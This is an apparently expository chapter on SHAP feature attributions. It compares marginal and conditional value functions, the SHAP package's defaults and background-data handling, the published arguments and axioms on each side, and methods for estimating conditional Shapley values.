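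KernelSHAP is not among these choices. An older version of SHAP's documentation listed "kernel" as an algorithm that users could request from Explainer, but the current version doesn't. To run KernelSHAP, users have to call KernelExplainer directly. KernelSHAP remains a default in some other software. For example, Endgame, a machine-learning library, uses KernelExplainer for models whose type it doesn't recognise.

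Explainer follows the same rule for tree models as TreeExplainer, so Explainer(model) and Explainer(model, data) can also compute different quantities.

Users can also choose the Partition masker, which groups correlated features. It still takes missing values from background rows, but it adds and removes closely related features together, which avoids some unrealistic inputs. The results are Owen values, which extend Shapley values to players who belong to groups. They can differ from ordinary Shapley values even with the same background data.

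### How the defaults changed

The 2017 paper defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones. The 2018 paper on trees presented path-dependent TreeSHAP as an estimate of the conditional expectation.

By January 2019, TreeExplainer also had a setting called feature_dependence="independent", according to SHAP's *Release notes*. The package later replaced it with feature_perturbation="interventional", a name that describes what the algorithm does to the inputs instead of suggesting an assumption about the data.

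Lundberg explained the reasoning in 2019 in the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*. He argued that causal inference gives a reason to break the dependence between features without requiring them to be independent. He acknowledged that assuming independence might look like a terrible approximation, since features are never independent in practice. He regretted leaving the causal argument out of the final 2017 paper, and wrote that SHAP now used "the interventional (causal) method of feature perturbation by default".

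According to older documentation, TreeExplainer's default setting was "interventional", but TreeExplainer switched to path-dependent values if the user supplied no background data. Laberge and Pequignot also noted in 2022 that the interventional algorithm ran by default whenever users provided a reference dataset.

Version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025, made this switch explicit by naming the default "auto". With "auto", TreeExplainer uses the interventional algorithm if it has background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. According to the documentation, requesting "interventional" without background data will cause an error in a future version.

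The same release introduced KernelExplainer's limit of ten features, which the developers had announced in January 2019. Version 0.52.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The notes for the next release candidate, 0.53.0rc0, list no change to the default expectation.

### How background data change the question

Marginal attributions explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction for the background data, so changing the background changes what they explain. For example, a lender could reasonably compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or only with approved ones.

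In the worked example, the prediction for (1,1) is 2. The base value and the marginal attributions depend on the background:

| Background | Base value | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rows | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Only the five rows with x1 = 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only the five rows with x2 = 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| (0,0) and (1,1), with equal weight | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The mean input, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
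| A single row of zeros | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If every background row has x1 = 1, feature 1 gets no credit because it doesn't distinguish the explained input from the comparison group.

For larger problems, KernelExplainer's documentation suggests using either a single reference value or a k-means summary, which replaces groups of similar rows with their averages. With two clusters, k-means could summarise the ten rows as (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.8), each standing for five rows. For the formula x1(1 + x2), these centres happen to give the same attributions as the full data. But a decision tree that splits both features at 0.5 treats the centres as (0, 0) and (1, 1). This leaves out the two rows in which the features differ, so the attributions become 0.75 and 0.25.

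Using the mean as the only background row has the same drawbacks as equation 12.

**Subsampling.** The package may use far fewer background rows than the user supplies. The Independent masker, its standard way of filling in missing features, keeps at most 100 rows by default, according to SHAP's documentation. Despite its name, this masker takes the values for all missing features from the same row instead of drawing each feature separately.

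In the earlier source code, the class shared by the explainers wraps a plain table of data in this masker. A user who gives TreeExplainer 50,000 rows may therefore get an average over only 100, the low end of the 100 to 1,000 rows its documentation recommends. To use 1,000 rows, the user can create an Independent masker with max_samples=1000 and pass it to Explainer.

Since version 0.52.0, the package has logged a message when it subsamples the background data, but at the INFO level, which Python hides by default.

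More background rows reduce the sampling error but take longer to process. For R's kernelshap package, RDocumentation recommends up to 500 rows from the training data. It also allows a single row if the features have a natural "off" value, as in images of handwritten digits. A larger sample can't correct for the wrong comparison group, such as approved applicants used to represent all applicants.

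### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should publish attributions together with the assumptions behind them, and propose a reporting checklist. For the SHAP package, a reader needs the following to reproduce the numbers:

- **Software:** the package version and the explainer that ran. "We used SHAP" is not enough, and neither is "we used Explainer", because Explainer selects among several algorithms.
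- **Value function:** marginal, conditional or path-dependent, including the masker or the feature_perturbation setting. For a conditional method, the report should also describe how it estimated the distribution of the missing features.
- **Background data:** the population, the number of rows left after subsampling, and how the researchers selected them. The exact rows are best, or at least the random seed. For a k-means summary, the report should include the centres and their weights.
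- **Output and base value:** the quantity that the attributions add up to, such as a probability or log-odds, and the average from which they start.
- **Estimation settings:** for a sampling method, the number of evaluations and the random seed, plus any limit on the number of features.
- **The fitted model:** for path-dependent values, the trees themselves with their covers, since another model with identical predictions can give different attributions.

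The output scale matters because averaging probabilities before converting them to log-odds gives a different result from averaging afterward. Suppose two background rows have predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Their average is 0.7, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.85. Converting each probability first gives log-odds of 0 and 2.20, which average about 1.10. KernelExplainer with its logit link averages the probabilities first, while TreeExplainer averages an XGBoost classifier's log-odds by default. Both report attributions in log-odds, but their base values and attributions can differ even with the same model and background data.

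For TreeExplainer, much of this fits in one sentence: "We computed marginal Shapley values of the model's log-odds with TreeExplainer in SHAP 0.52.0, using the attached 100 training rows as background data; the base value was −1.3."

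## The argument for marginal expectations

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, contend that the marginal expectation is itself the right definition. They argue from causal theory, while Sundararajan and Najmi criticise the conditional version on the basis of axioms.

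### Seeing and setting

Ice-cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather. High sales are a reason to expect more drownings, but a price cut that doubled sales would not cause any. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference, the do-operator. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where we see that X equals x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average Y would have if we set X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it.

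Janzing and colleagues consider three features that share a common cause Z and that all affect an outcome Y. If we set X1 to x1, the average outcome is

E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = ∫∫ E[Y | x1, x2, x3] p(x2, x3) dx2 dx3

If we only observed that X1 equals x1, the formula would contain p(x2, x3 | x1) instead, because the observed value is evidence about Z and therefore about the other two features. Setting X1 ourselves provides no such evidence. It breaks the dependence between X1 and the other features, but X2 and X3 still depend on each other.

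### From real features to model inputs

Real features can also cause each other. More education may raise a person's income, so setting education could also change income, and we would need to know all such effects to work out the result. Janzing and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing an object's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The two are normally equal, but a bank clerk could enter an income of 50,000 for an applicant who earns 30,000. This would change the model's output without changing anything about the applicant.

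Let Y = f(X) be the model's output, S the inputs we set, and R the remaining inputs. The derivation has three steps:

1. Setting X_S to x_S disconnects these inputs from the true features, so the output becomes f(x_S, X_R).
2. The inputs in R still equal the object's true features.
3. Entering numbers into a model does not affect any true feature, so X_R keeps its usual joint distribution p(X_R).

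Averaging the output over this distribution gives

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R)

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation, equation 11 of the 2017 paper. Lundberg and Lee reached it by assuming independent features, but this derivation requires only that the inputs cause the output. In the worked example, the average output is 1.6 among cases where we observe x2 = 1, but 1.0 if we set x2 to 1, because setting x2 does not make x1 = 1 more likely.

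Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. They name the methods of Aas and colleagues and the 2018 TreeSHAP paper as examples. They also acknowledge that their main ideas were already in Datta, Sen and Zick's paper on QII, at least implicitly.

The derivation correctly gives the model's average output when we take a random case and overwrite its inputs in S with x_S. The output we should expect for a case about which we know only x_S is instead the conditional expectation. The do-operator does not determine which of these two quantities we should use when we "remove" a feature.

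Rozenfeld makes the stronger claim that the conditional version is fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation. In the worked example, crediting feature 1 first gives conditional attributions of 0.9 and 0.2, which Rozenfeld associates with X1 causing X2. Crediting feature 2 first gives 0.4 and 0.7, which Rozenfeld associates with X2 causing X1. The conditional Shapley values, 0.65 and 0.45, average these attributions. But every two-feature Shapley value is an average over two orders, whichever value function we use, so the averaging doesn't imply anything about causation. Learning that x1 = 1 can change what we expect x2 to be even if neither feature causes the other.

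### A feature the model does not use

Janzing and colleagues' main example is a model that returns x1 and ignores x2. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 is an exact copy of X1. For the input (1,1), the results are:

| Version | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

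If we know that x2 = 1, we also know that x1 = 1, so the conditional v({2}) is 1. Feature 2 therefore gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, half of the total, although the model never uses it. Overwriting X2 changes no prediction, so its marginal attribution is 0.

An unused feature can receive conditional attribution even if it is an inexact copy of a used one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example in which X2 agrees with X1 with probability p. For the input (1,1), the unused feature's conditional attribution is ½(p − 0.5), or 0.15 with the 80% agreement of the worked example.

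Rozenfeld gives a formula for linear models with two features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, assuming that the average of each feature given the other is a linear function of the other. If the model ignores feature 1 and multiplies feature 2 by β2, feature 1 gets a conditional attribution of ½ρβ2x1. This attribution changes with x1, even though x1 has no effect on the model's output.

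*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that a feature's marginal attribution is always zero if f does not use that feature. For conditional attributions, the proof also requires the unused feature to be independent of all the others.

### Axioms about v and axioms about f

This example does not violate the dummy property, because Shapley's axioms apply to v. Although f ignores feature 2, the feature is not a dummy for the conditional v, since v({2}) is 0.5 higher than v(∅).

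Both sides accept this. Janzing and colleagues reply that we care about whether f depends on the feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, counters that Sundararajan and Najmi introduced the dummy axiom for f as a new requirement, and that the conditional version breaks none of the original axioms. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call the two kinds of requirement game-theoretic axioms and functional axioms. They developed the functional ones because the game-theoretic ones can be a poor guide to how a method behaves in practice.

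Whether the new axiom is desirable depends on what Kumar and colleagues call the "indirect influence" debate. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's neighbourhood but not their race, and the two are closely correlated. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional attribution for race could make an auditor believe the model uses race directly. Kumar and colleagues also describe the opposite view, that such an attribution is useful because it can reveal that neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

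If X2 is an exact copy of X1, a model that returns x1 and one that returns x2 have the same conditional attributions, 0.25 for each feature. Marginal attributions instead give all the credit to the feature that the model uses. However, the two models make the same prediction for every real case, so their marginal attributions differ only because they are computed by running the models on off-manifold inputs such as (1,0).

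### Sundararajan and Najmi's criticism

Sundararajan and Najmi want the axioms to hold for the model f. They examine the conditional version in its most direct form, which averages the predictions for the data rows that exactly match the known values. One of their examples has two features and two models, where ε is a very small probability:

| Probability | x1 | x2 | First model, x2² | Second model, x1 | Sum of the models |
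|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Conditional expectations can violate the dummy property, which requires that a feature the model ignores get no credit. The first model ignores x1. It returns 25 for the input (5,5), and its average output is about 2.5. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the first row, so each feature, including x1, gets half of the difference, or 11.25.

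Linearity requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi treat the first model as a function of x2 alone, which gives x2 an attribution of 22.5, and the second as a function of x1 alone, which gives x2 an attribution of 0. For the sum of the models, x2 gets (30 − 3.5)/2 = 13.25 instead of 22.5.

But this failure occurs only because the list of features changes from one model to the next. If we include both features every time, x2 gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, for a total of 13.25. With a fixed list of features, conditional Shapley values are always linear in f. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity for an ensemble of two small trees, but using the full list of features to explain each tree would avoid them.

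Kumar and colleagues show, however, that conditional attributions can change when we add a redundant copy of a feature. Suppose we add a third feature to the worked example that always equals feature 2, and the model ignores it. Feature 1's conditional attribution falls from 0.65 to 0.57. Feature 2 and its copy split 0.53 equally, compared with 0.45 for feature 2 before we added the copy. The marginal attributions stay at 0.8 and 0.3, with 0 for the copy.

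**Demand monotonicity** requires that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature should not lower its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi test this with the model 100x1 + x2 and three equally likely rows, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Changing the explained input from (1,0) to (1,1) raises the prediction by 1, but the conditional attribution of x2 falls from about 16.1 to −7.9, because x2 = 0 occurs only with x1 = 1 and so is a sign of a high prediction. The marginal attribution of x2 rises from −0.67 to 0.33.

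### When every value is unique

Exact matching also breaks down with continuous data. If each of the explained input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, then knowing any one of them leaves a single matching row, the explained input itself. Every coalition except the empty one then has the value f(x). Whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same attribution:

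φ_i = [ f(x) − v(∅) ] / M

If a model with ten features predicts 200 and its average prediction is 150, splitting the difference equally gives each feature 5, regardless of how the model uses it.

Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model with a lasso penalty to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The ten features were age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, but the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one serum measurement. The conditional version still gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, which made every value unique, the conditional version gave all ten features identical attributions.

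They also tried counting a row as a match if its known features were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explained input's values. This reduced the problem, but the attributions depended on the tolerance, which they saw no clear way to choose.

Exact matching causes the identical attributions, and other estimators, such as those of Aas and colleagues, avoid them. But a better estimator would still credit features the model does not use, because that credit is part of the conditional Shapley value whenever those features help predict the model's output.

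### Baseline Shapley

As an alternative, Sundararajan and Najmi propose the baseline version of the Shapley value, which they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that, apart from technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies six axioms about f: efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires that the attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

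This theorem is closer to what users want than Shapley's, because it concerns the model itself. But it covers only methods that depend on the model, the explained input and a baseline. Conditional attributions also depend on the data distribution, so the theorem excludes them by assumption. The theorem also lets the user choose the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider useful. For example, a lender could give the baseline the same age as the rejected applicant, so that the explanation credits only features the applicant can change.

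The result also depends on demand monotonicity. If we replace it with a proportionality axiom, the only remaining method is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the model (x1 + x2)³, the baseline (0,0) and the input (5,1), Baseline Shapley attributes 170 to x1 and 46 to x2, while integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs.

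Marginal Shapley values are averages of Baseline Shapley values, so they keep most of these properties, including dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity, but they can violate symmetry. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, with averages of 1.9 and 1.5. For the input (2,2), the attributions are 0.1 and 0.5, even though both features have the same value and the same role in the model.

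Janzing and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that the attributions explain why a prediction differs from the average, and a value further from its own average contributes more to that difference. The example is not evidence for either marginal or conditional expectations, because the two are equal when features are independent.

### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional Shapley values numerically, using linear models. They took the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), as the true attribution and measured how far each kind of Shapley value was from it.

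The first two experiments each had 1,000 runs and used normally distributed features with random covariances. One had three features, one with a coefficient of zero, and the other had ten, three with coefficients of zero. A third experiment used 10,299 smartphone recordings of people's movements. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four of the 561 recorded features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained one prediction. They computed the marginal values with KernelExplainer and the conditional ones with shapr, an R package that implements the methods of Aas and colleagues. They concluded that the marginal expectation was the better choice.

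These experiments cannot settle the dispute, because they measure error against the marginal Shapley value. For a linear model, that value is α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), the Linear SHAP formula, so exact marginal values would have no error by definition, while exact conditional values would count as wrong whenever they differed from the marginal ones. In the earlier Linear SHAP example with the model f = x1, each of the two exact conditional values would have an error of 0.15.

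The marginal values in the experiments still had small errors because KernelExplainer estimated each feature's mean from a sample. The feature's coefficient multiplies this error, so the marginal results were most precise for the features that the model ignored, whose coefficients were zero.

### What "interventional" does not mean

In Janzing and colleagues' argument, the intervention changes a model's inputs. They state that Y is the system's output, not a property of the external world, and that their result requires no knowledge of how real features affect each other. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) do take those effects into account in *Causal Shapley Values*. They called their version "causal" because "interventional" already referred to explanations of the algorithm alone.

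Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Entering a higher sales figure raises the model's prediction, although selling more ice cream would not cause any drownings.

They also prove when changing an input does reveal a real cause. They measure the average change in the prediction when a feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other inputs stay the same. This is non-zero for exactly those features that directly cause the outcome, provided that:

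- the data include all relevant variables,
- no feature is an effect of the outcome,
- the model reproduces the outcome's conditional probabilities exactly, and
- the statistical dependences in the data match the causal relationships.

Few real datasets meet all these conditions. Even when they hold, a feature that affects the outcome only through another feature in the model has no effect by this measure.

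Sarpong and Commey list "mechanism discovery" among the natural uses of interventional Shapley values, assuming that one can intervene on the features independently. One can always do this with a model's inputs, but often not with the things they measure. Without further causal assumptions, these values show only how the model itself works.

SHAP's documentation contains a similar warning. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, write that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, trained an XGBoost model to predict who would renew, and compared the SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation:

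| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more reports, more renewals | none | customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | larger discount, fewer renewals | slightly positive | sales staff offer larger discounts to less interested customers |
| Advertising spending | more spending, more renewals | none | spending rises with usage and recent upgrades |
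| Economy | better economy, more renewals | positive | unrelated to the other causes of renewal |

Dillon and colleagues ran Explainer without background data, so these are path-dependent values. But switching to marginal values would not solve the problem, because the model has learned these correlations. Entering a larger discount lowers the predicted chance of renewal, and a marginal attribution describes this correctly, but it does not show that discounts cause customers to leave.

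Estimating real effects requires other methods. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which removes the part of a feature and of the outcome that other measured variables can predict, then checks whether the remainders are related. They correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals, but still estimated a large negative effect for discounts because the data did not include how much each customer needed the product. To learn whether discounts keep customers, the company would need some randomness in who receives them, ideally from an experiment.

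## Estimating conditional expectations

The marginal version fills in missing features with values from background rows. The conditional version requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which differs for every coalition and every explained input.

The obvious estimator averages the model's output over the rows that match the known values, as in the worked example. It becomes exact as the number of matching rows grows, but that number falls quickly as more values are known. Among 1,000 rows of independent binary features, each equal to 1 half the time, about 500 match one known value, 31 match five and one matches ten. With continuous features, usually no row matches exactly.

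*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) divides these methods into two groups. Monte Carlo methods generate values for the missing features, run the model on the completed inputs and average the outputs. Regression methods predict the model's output directly from the known features. Both kinds only estimate v(S), and the Shapley formula or KernelSHAP's regression then turns these values into attributions as before.

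### Normal distributions and copulas

The simplest method of Aas and colleagues assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. It needs only the features' means μ and their covariance matrix Σ, both estimated from the training data. Given the known features S, the missing features R are again normally distributed, with

mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

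Here Σ_RS contains the covariances between missing and known features, and the other blocks follow the same pattern. The method draws the missing values from this distribution and averages the model's outputs.

For two features with standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2 and correlation ρ, the distribution of X2 given x1 has

mean = μ_2 + ρ (σ_2/σ_1)(x1 − μ_1)

variance = σ_2² (1 − ρ²)

Suppose height has a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, weight has a mean of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 15 kg, and their correlation is 0.6. For someone 185 cm tall, the method draws weights with a mean of 70 + 0.6·1.5·15 = 83.5 kg and a standard deviation of 15·0.8 = 12 kg. The marginal version draws weights from the whole population, whose mean is 70 kg.

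The two binary features in the worked example also have a correlation of 0.6. Given x2 = 1, the formulas give X1 a mean of 0.8, which is correct, and a standard deviation of 0.4. But the draws are spread around 0.8 instead of being 0 or 1. This doesn't affect the result for the formula x1(1 + x2), because the output is linear in the missing feature, and v({2}) is 0.8·2 = 1.6. With a decision tree that splits at 0.5, however, only 77% of the draws count as 1. So v({2}) is 1.55 and v({1}) is 1.77, which gives attributions of 0.66 and 0.44 instead of 0.65 and 0.45.

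The error can be much larger if the dependence is nonlinear. In the earlier example with X2 = X1², the Gaussian method captures none of the dependence between the features.

For skewed features, Aas and colleagues use a Gaussian copula. A copula describes how features depend on each other once each value has been replaced by its rank. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each value to its rank, and the rank to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. A value at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28.
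2. Draw the missing features on this new scale with the Gaussian formulas.
3. Convert the draws back, so that 1.28 becomes the feature's own 90th percentile.

With the copula method, draws for income, for example, have the same skewed distribution as real incomes. But the method still assumes that the converted features depend on each other as normal variables do, so it also fails to capture the relationship X2 = X1². Neither method can handle categorical features unless the user first converts the categories to numbers.

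### Weighting similar rows

Aas and colleagues' third method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses the training rows themselves and gives more weight to those that resemble the explained input on the known features:

D_i = √[ (x_S − x_S^i)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − x_S^i) / |S| ]

w_i = exp( −D_i² / (2σ²) )

v(S) ≈ Σ_i w_i f(x_S, x_R^i) / Σ_i w_i

D_i is the distance to row i, adjusted for the features' scales and correlations. To save time, the method can keep only the rows with the largest weights, for example those that make up 90% of the total weight.

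The result depends on the bandwidth σ. If we know only that x2 = 1 in the worked example, the rows with x2 = 1 are at distance 0 and the others at distance 2. With σ = 0.1, the others get almost no weight, and v({2}) has the correct value of 1.6. With σ = 1, each of them gets a weight of 0.14, and v({2}) is 1.46 if we keep all ten rows. As σ grows further, v({2}) approaches the marginal value of 1.0, because the weights no longer reflect the dependence between the features. If σ is too small, however, there can be too few rows for a stable average. Aas and colleagues either fix σ at 0.1 or choose it with AICc, a criterion that balances a model's fit against its complexity.

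They found that weighting rows worked very well when few features were known, but that the Gaussian and copula methods worked better when many were known. They therefore also tested a combination that weights rows for coalitions of up to three features and uses the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones.

### The simulations of Aas and colleagues

To measure accuracy, Aas and colleagues simulated data from known distributions, for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. In each setting, they trained models on ten samples of 2,000 rows and explained 100 new inputs for each sample. They used linear regressions and XGBoost models of step functions, except in the last setting, where they used only XGBoost.

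| Features | Dependence | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 3, normal | correlations from 0 to 0.98 | Gaussian |
| 3, skewed with heavy tails | rising with skewness | Gaussian or copula when skewness is high |
| 3, in two clusters | rising with the distance between clusters | weighted rows, especially for distant clusters |
| 10, normal | a range of correlations | Gaussian in most cases |
| 10, skewed with heavy tails | fixed, to resemble bank data | weighted rows combined with Gaussian |

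For the linear model with three normal features, KernelSHAP was accurate when the features were independent, but all the new methods beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The last setting in the table had these mean absolute errors:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Weighted rows | 0.307 |
| Weighted rows and copula | 0.236 |
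| Weighted rows and Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best combination reduced KernelSHAP's error by 83%. KernelSHAP already evaluated every coalition, so sampling more would not have helped. With ten normally distributed features, path-dependent TreeSHAP was slightly better than KernelSHAP at low and medium correlations and worse at high ones.

All these errors are distances from the conditional Shapley value. KernelSHAP estimates the marginal value, so it would score badly here even if it estimated that value perfectly. Janzing and colleagues' experiments measured errors from the marginal value, so they had the opposite bias. The simulations therefore show which methods estimate conditional values well, but not whether conditional values are the right target.

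Aas and colleagues also explained an XGBoost model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. KernelSHAP and the combined method largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the others, but disagreed strongly on two that were not. For one customer, the group of related features that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The true conditional Shapley values are unknown for real data, so this comparison can't show which method came closer to them.

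### Conditional trees and generative networks

Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas proposed in 2020 using decision trees to find training rows similar to the explained input. For each coalition, their method trains a tree that predicts all the missing features from the known ones. It then finds the leaf that contains the explained input and draws the missing values from the training rows in that leaf. Unlike the Gaussian and copula methods, it accepts categorical features directly.

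The tree splits only if a statistical test detects dependence, so it can miss real dependence in small samples. With the ten rows of the worked example, the link between the features is not significant at the 5% level, so the tree would not split and the method would return the marginal values. With 100 rows in the same proportions, the tree would split and the method would return the conditional values. The method also needs 16,382 trees for fourteen features, and Olsen and colleagues considered it infeasible for a census dataset with that many features.

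A single generative network can handle every coalition. VAEAC is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data resembling its training data. During training, VAEAC hides random sets of features and learns a distribution for them given the rest. To estimate v(S), it treats the features outside S as hidden, generates many values for them and averages the outputs of the model being explained. VAEAC can be much slower than the Gaussian method. For a dataset of about 4,000 shellfish with seven features, the whole calculation took more than two and a half hours with VAEAC, compared with under four minutes for the Gaussian method.

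### Regression on masked inputs

Regression methods avoid generating missing values. The conditional expectation is the best prediction of f(X) from the known features, in the sense that it minimises the mean squared error:

v(S) = the number c that minimises E[ (f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S ]

Any flexible regression trained to predict the model's outputs from the features in S therefore estimates v(S). In the worked example, a regression of the output on x2 alone predicts 1.6 when x2 = 1, which is the correct conditional value.

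One can train a separate regression for each coalition, or a single surrogate for all coalitions on masked inputs, in which a code replaces the missing values. Olsen and colleagues use zeros as the code and add M columns that record which features are missing. For example, if the third feature of (5, 0, 3) is missing, the surrogate receives (5, 0, 0) and the indicators (0, 0, 1), which distinguish the real zero from the masked one. Applying every coalition to every row turns a thousand training rows into 254,000 with eight features and 65.5 million with sixteen.

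In 2021, Frye and colleagues proposed a neural network that avoids this growth by drawing a random coalition for each row during training. It marks a missing feature with a value that never occurs in the data, without using indicators. Olsen and colleagues added indicators and trained the network on each coalition together with its complement. Their version was more accurate in most of their tests.

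Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, also train a single network, but they make sure that it handles the two extreme coalitions correctly. Their training data contain three copies of every row:

- the complete row, with the model's prediction as the target
- a fully masked row, with the average prediction as the target
- a partly masked row, in which each feature is missing with probability 1/2, with the model's prediction for the complete row as the target

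The mask values come from a real row whose prediction is within 0.1% of the average. If the network later has to explain that row, it can give the same output whether all features are known or all are missing. Unlike the baseline in Baseline Shapley, the mask is never an input to the explained model. It only marks which features are missing for the network.

This design has a drawback for numerical features, which have no indicators to show whether they are missing. If a feature's value equals its mask value, the network receives the same input whether the feature is known or missing, so the feature gets zero attribution even if its true conditional attribution is not zero. Because the network's output changes smoothly, values close to the mask value can have the same problem.

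A surrogate also has to be flexible enough to approximate the model. For example, when Olsen and colleagues added interactions to a linear model, separate linear regressions went from being among the best methods to performing poorly.

### RKHS-SHAP

Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, developed a method for kernel models, such as kernel ridge regression and support vector machines. These models predict from similarities to the training rows:

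f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x)

The function k, called a kernel, measures the similarity of two inputs, and has nothing to do with the Shapley kernel. If k is a product of one kernel per feature, it splits into a part k_S for the known features and a part k_R for the missing ones. The estimate is then

v(S) ≈ Σ_i α_i k_S(x_i, x) · Σ_j w_j k_R(x_i, x_j)

w = (K_S + nηI)⁻¹ k_S(x)

K_S is the matrix of similarities between the n training rows on the known features, k_S(x) lists each row's similarity to the input being explained, I is the identity matrix, and η controls how strongly the method smooths. The second sum estimates the average of k_R given the known features, so the method doesn't need random draws.

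Rearranging the sums gives v(S) ≈ Σ_j w_j f(x_S, x_R^j). RKHS-SHAP therefore weights real rows, like the third method of Aas and colleagues, but takes the weights from a regression. These weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. Too much smoothing shrinks v(S) towards zero, whereas a large bandwidth in their method leads to the marginal value. RKHS-SHAP also inverts a matrix with a row for every training case, which is slow for large datasets, although approximations can speed this up.

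Chau and colleagues tested RKHS-SHAP on 3,000 rows of banana-shaped data, in which X1 is normal with variance 10 and X2 is (X1² − 10)/b plus noise with variance 1. The two features have zero correlation, so the Gaussian method treats them as independent. RKHS-SHAP was more accurate for all five values of b, from 1 to 100.

However, Chau and colleagues' formulas for the true values assume that the best estimate of (X1² − 10)/b given x2 is x2 itself, which ignores the noise. That assumption is nearly correct for b = 1, where the noise makes up 1/201 of the variance of X2, but not for b = 10, where it makes up a third. The test is therefore good evidence only for the most strongly curved data.

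### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues compared most of these methods on simulated data with eight normally distributed features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and more distant ones were less correlated. They trained on 1,000 rows and explained 250 inputs.

On normal data, the Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate in most settings, as one would expect. VAEAC and conditional trees came next at low and medium correlations, and separate regressions came next at high ones. Marginal sampling worked well for independent features but was often the worst method when correlations were high. On skewed data from a Burr distribution, a method that assumed this distribution was the most accurate, and VAEAC was generally second.

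The methods also differed greatly in speed. In one setting, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain the 250 inputs, mostly because it had to run the explained model 15.9 million times. Separate projection pursuit regressions, which add up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features, took 100 seconds, nearly all of it for training. Olsen and colleagues' neural network took 7.5 hours to train and Frye and colleagues' took 14, but both then produced explanations within two seconds.

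For real data, the researchers used a criterion that does not require the true values, the average of

[ f(x) − v̂(S) ]²

over all coalitions and test inputs, where v̂(S) is a method's estimate. This average equals the method's squared error plus a constant, the part of the prediction that the known features cannot determine. The constant is the same for every method, so lower scores are better, but nobody knows how low a perfect method would score. Dashes mark methods that could not handle the data or would have taken too long:

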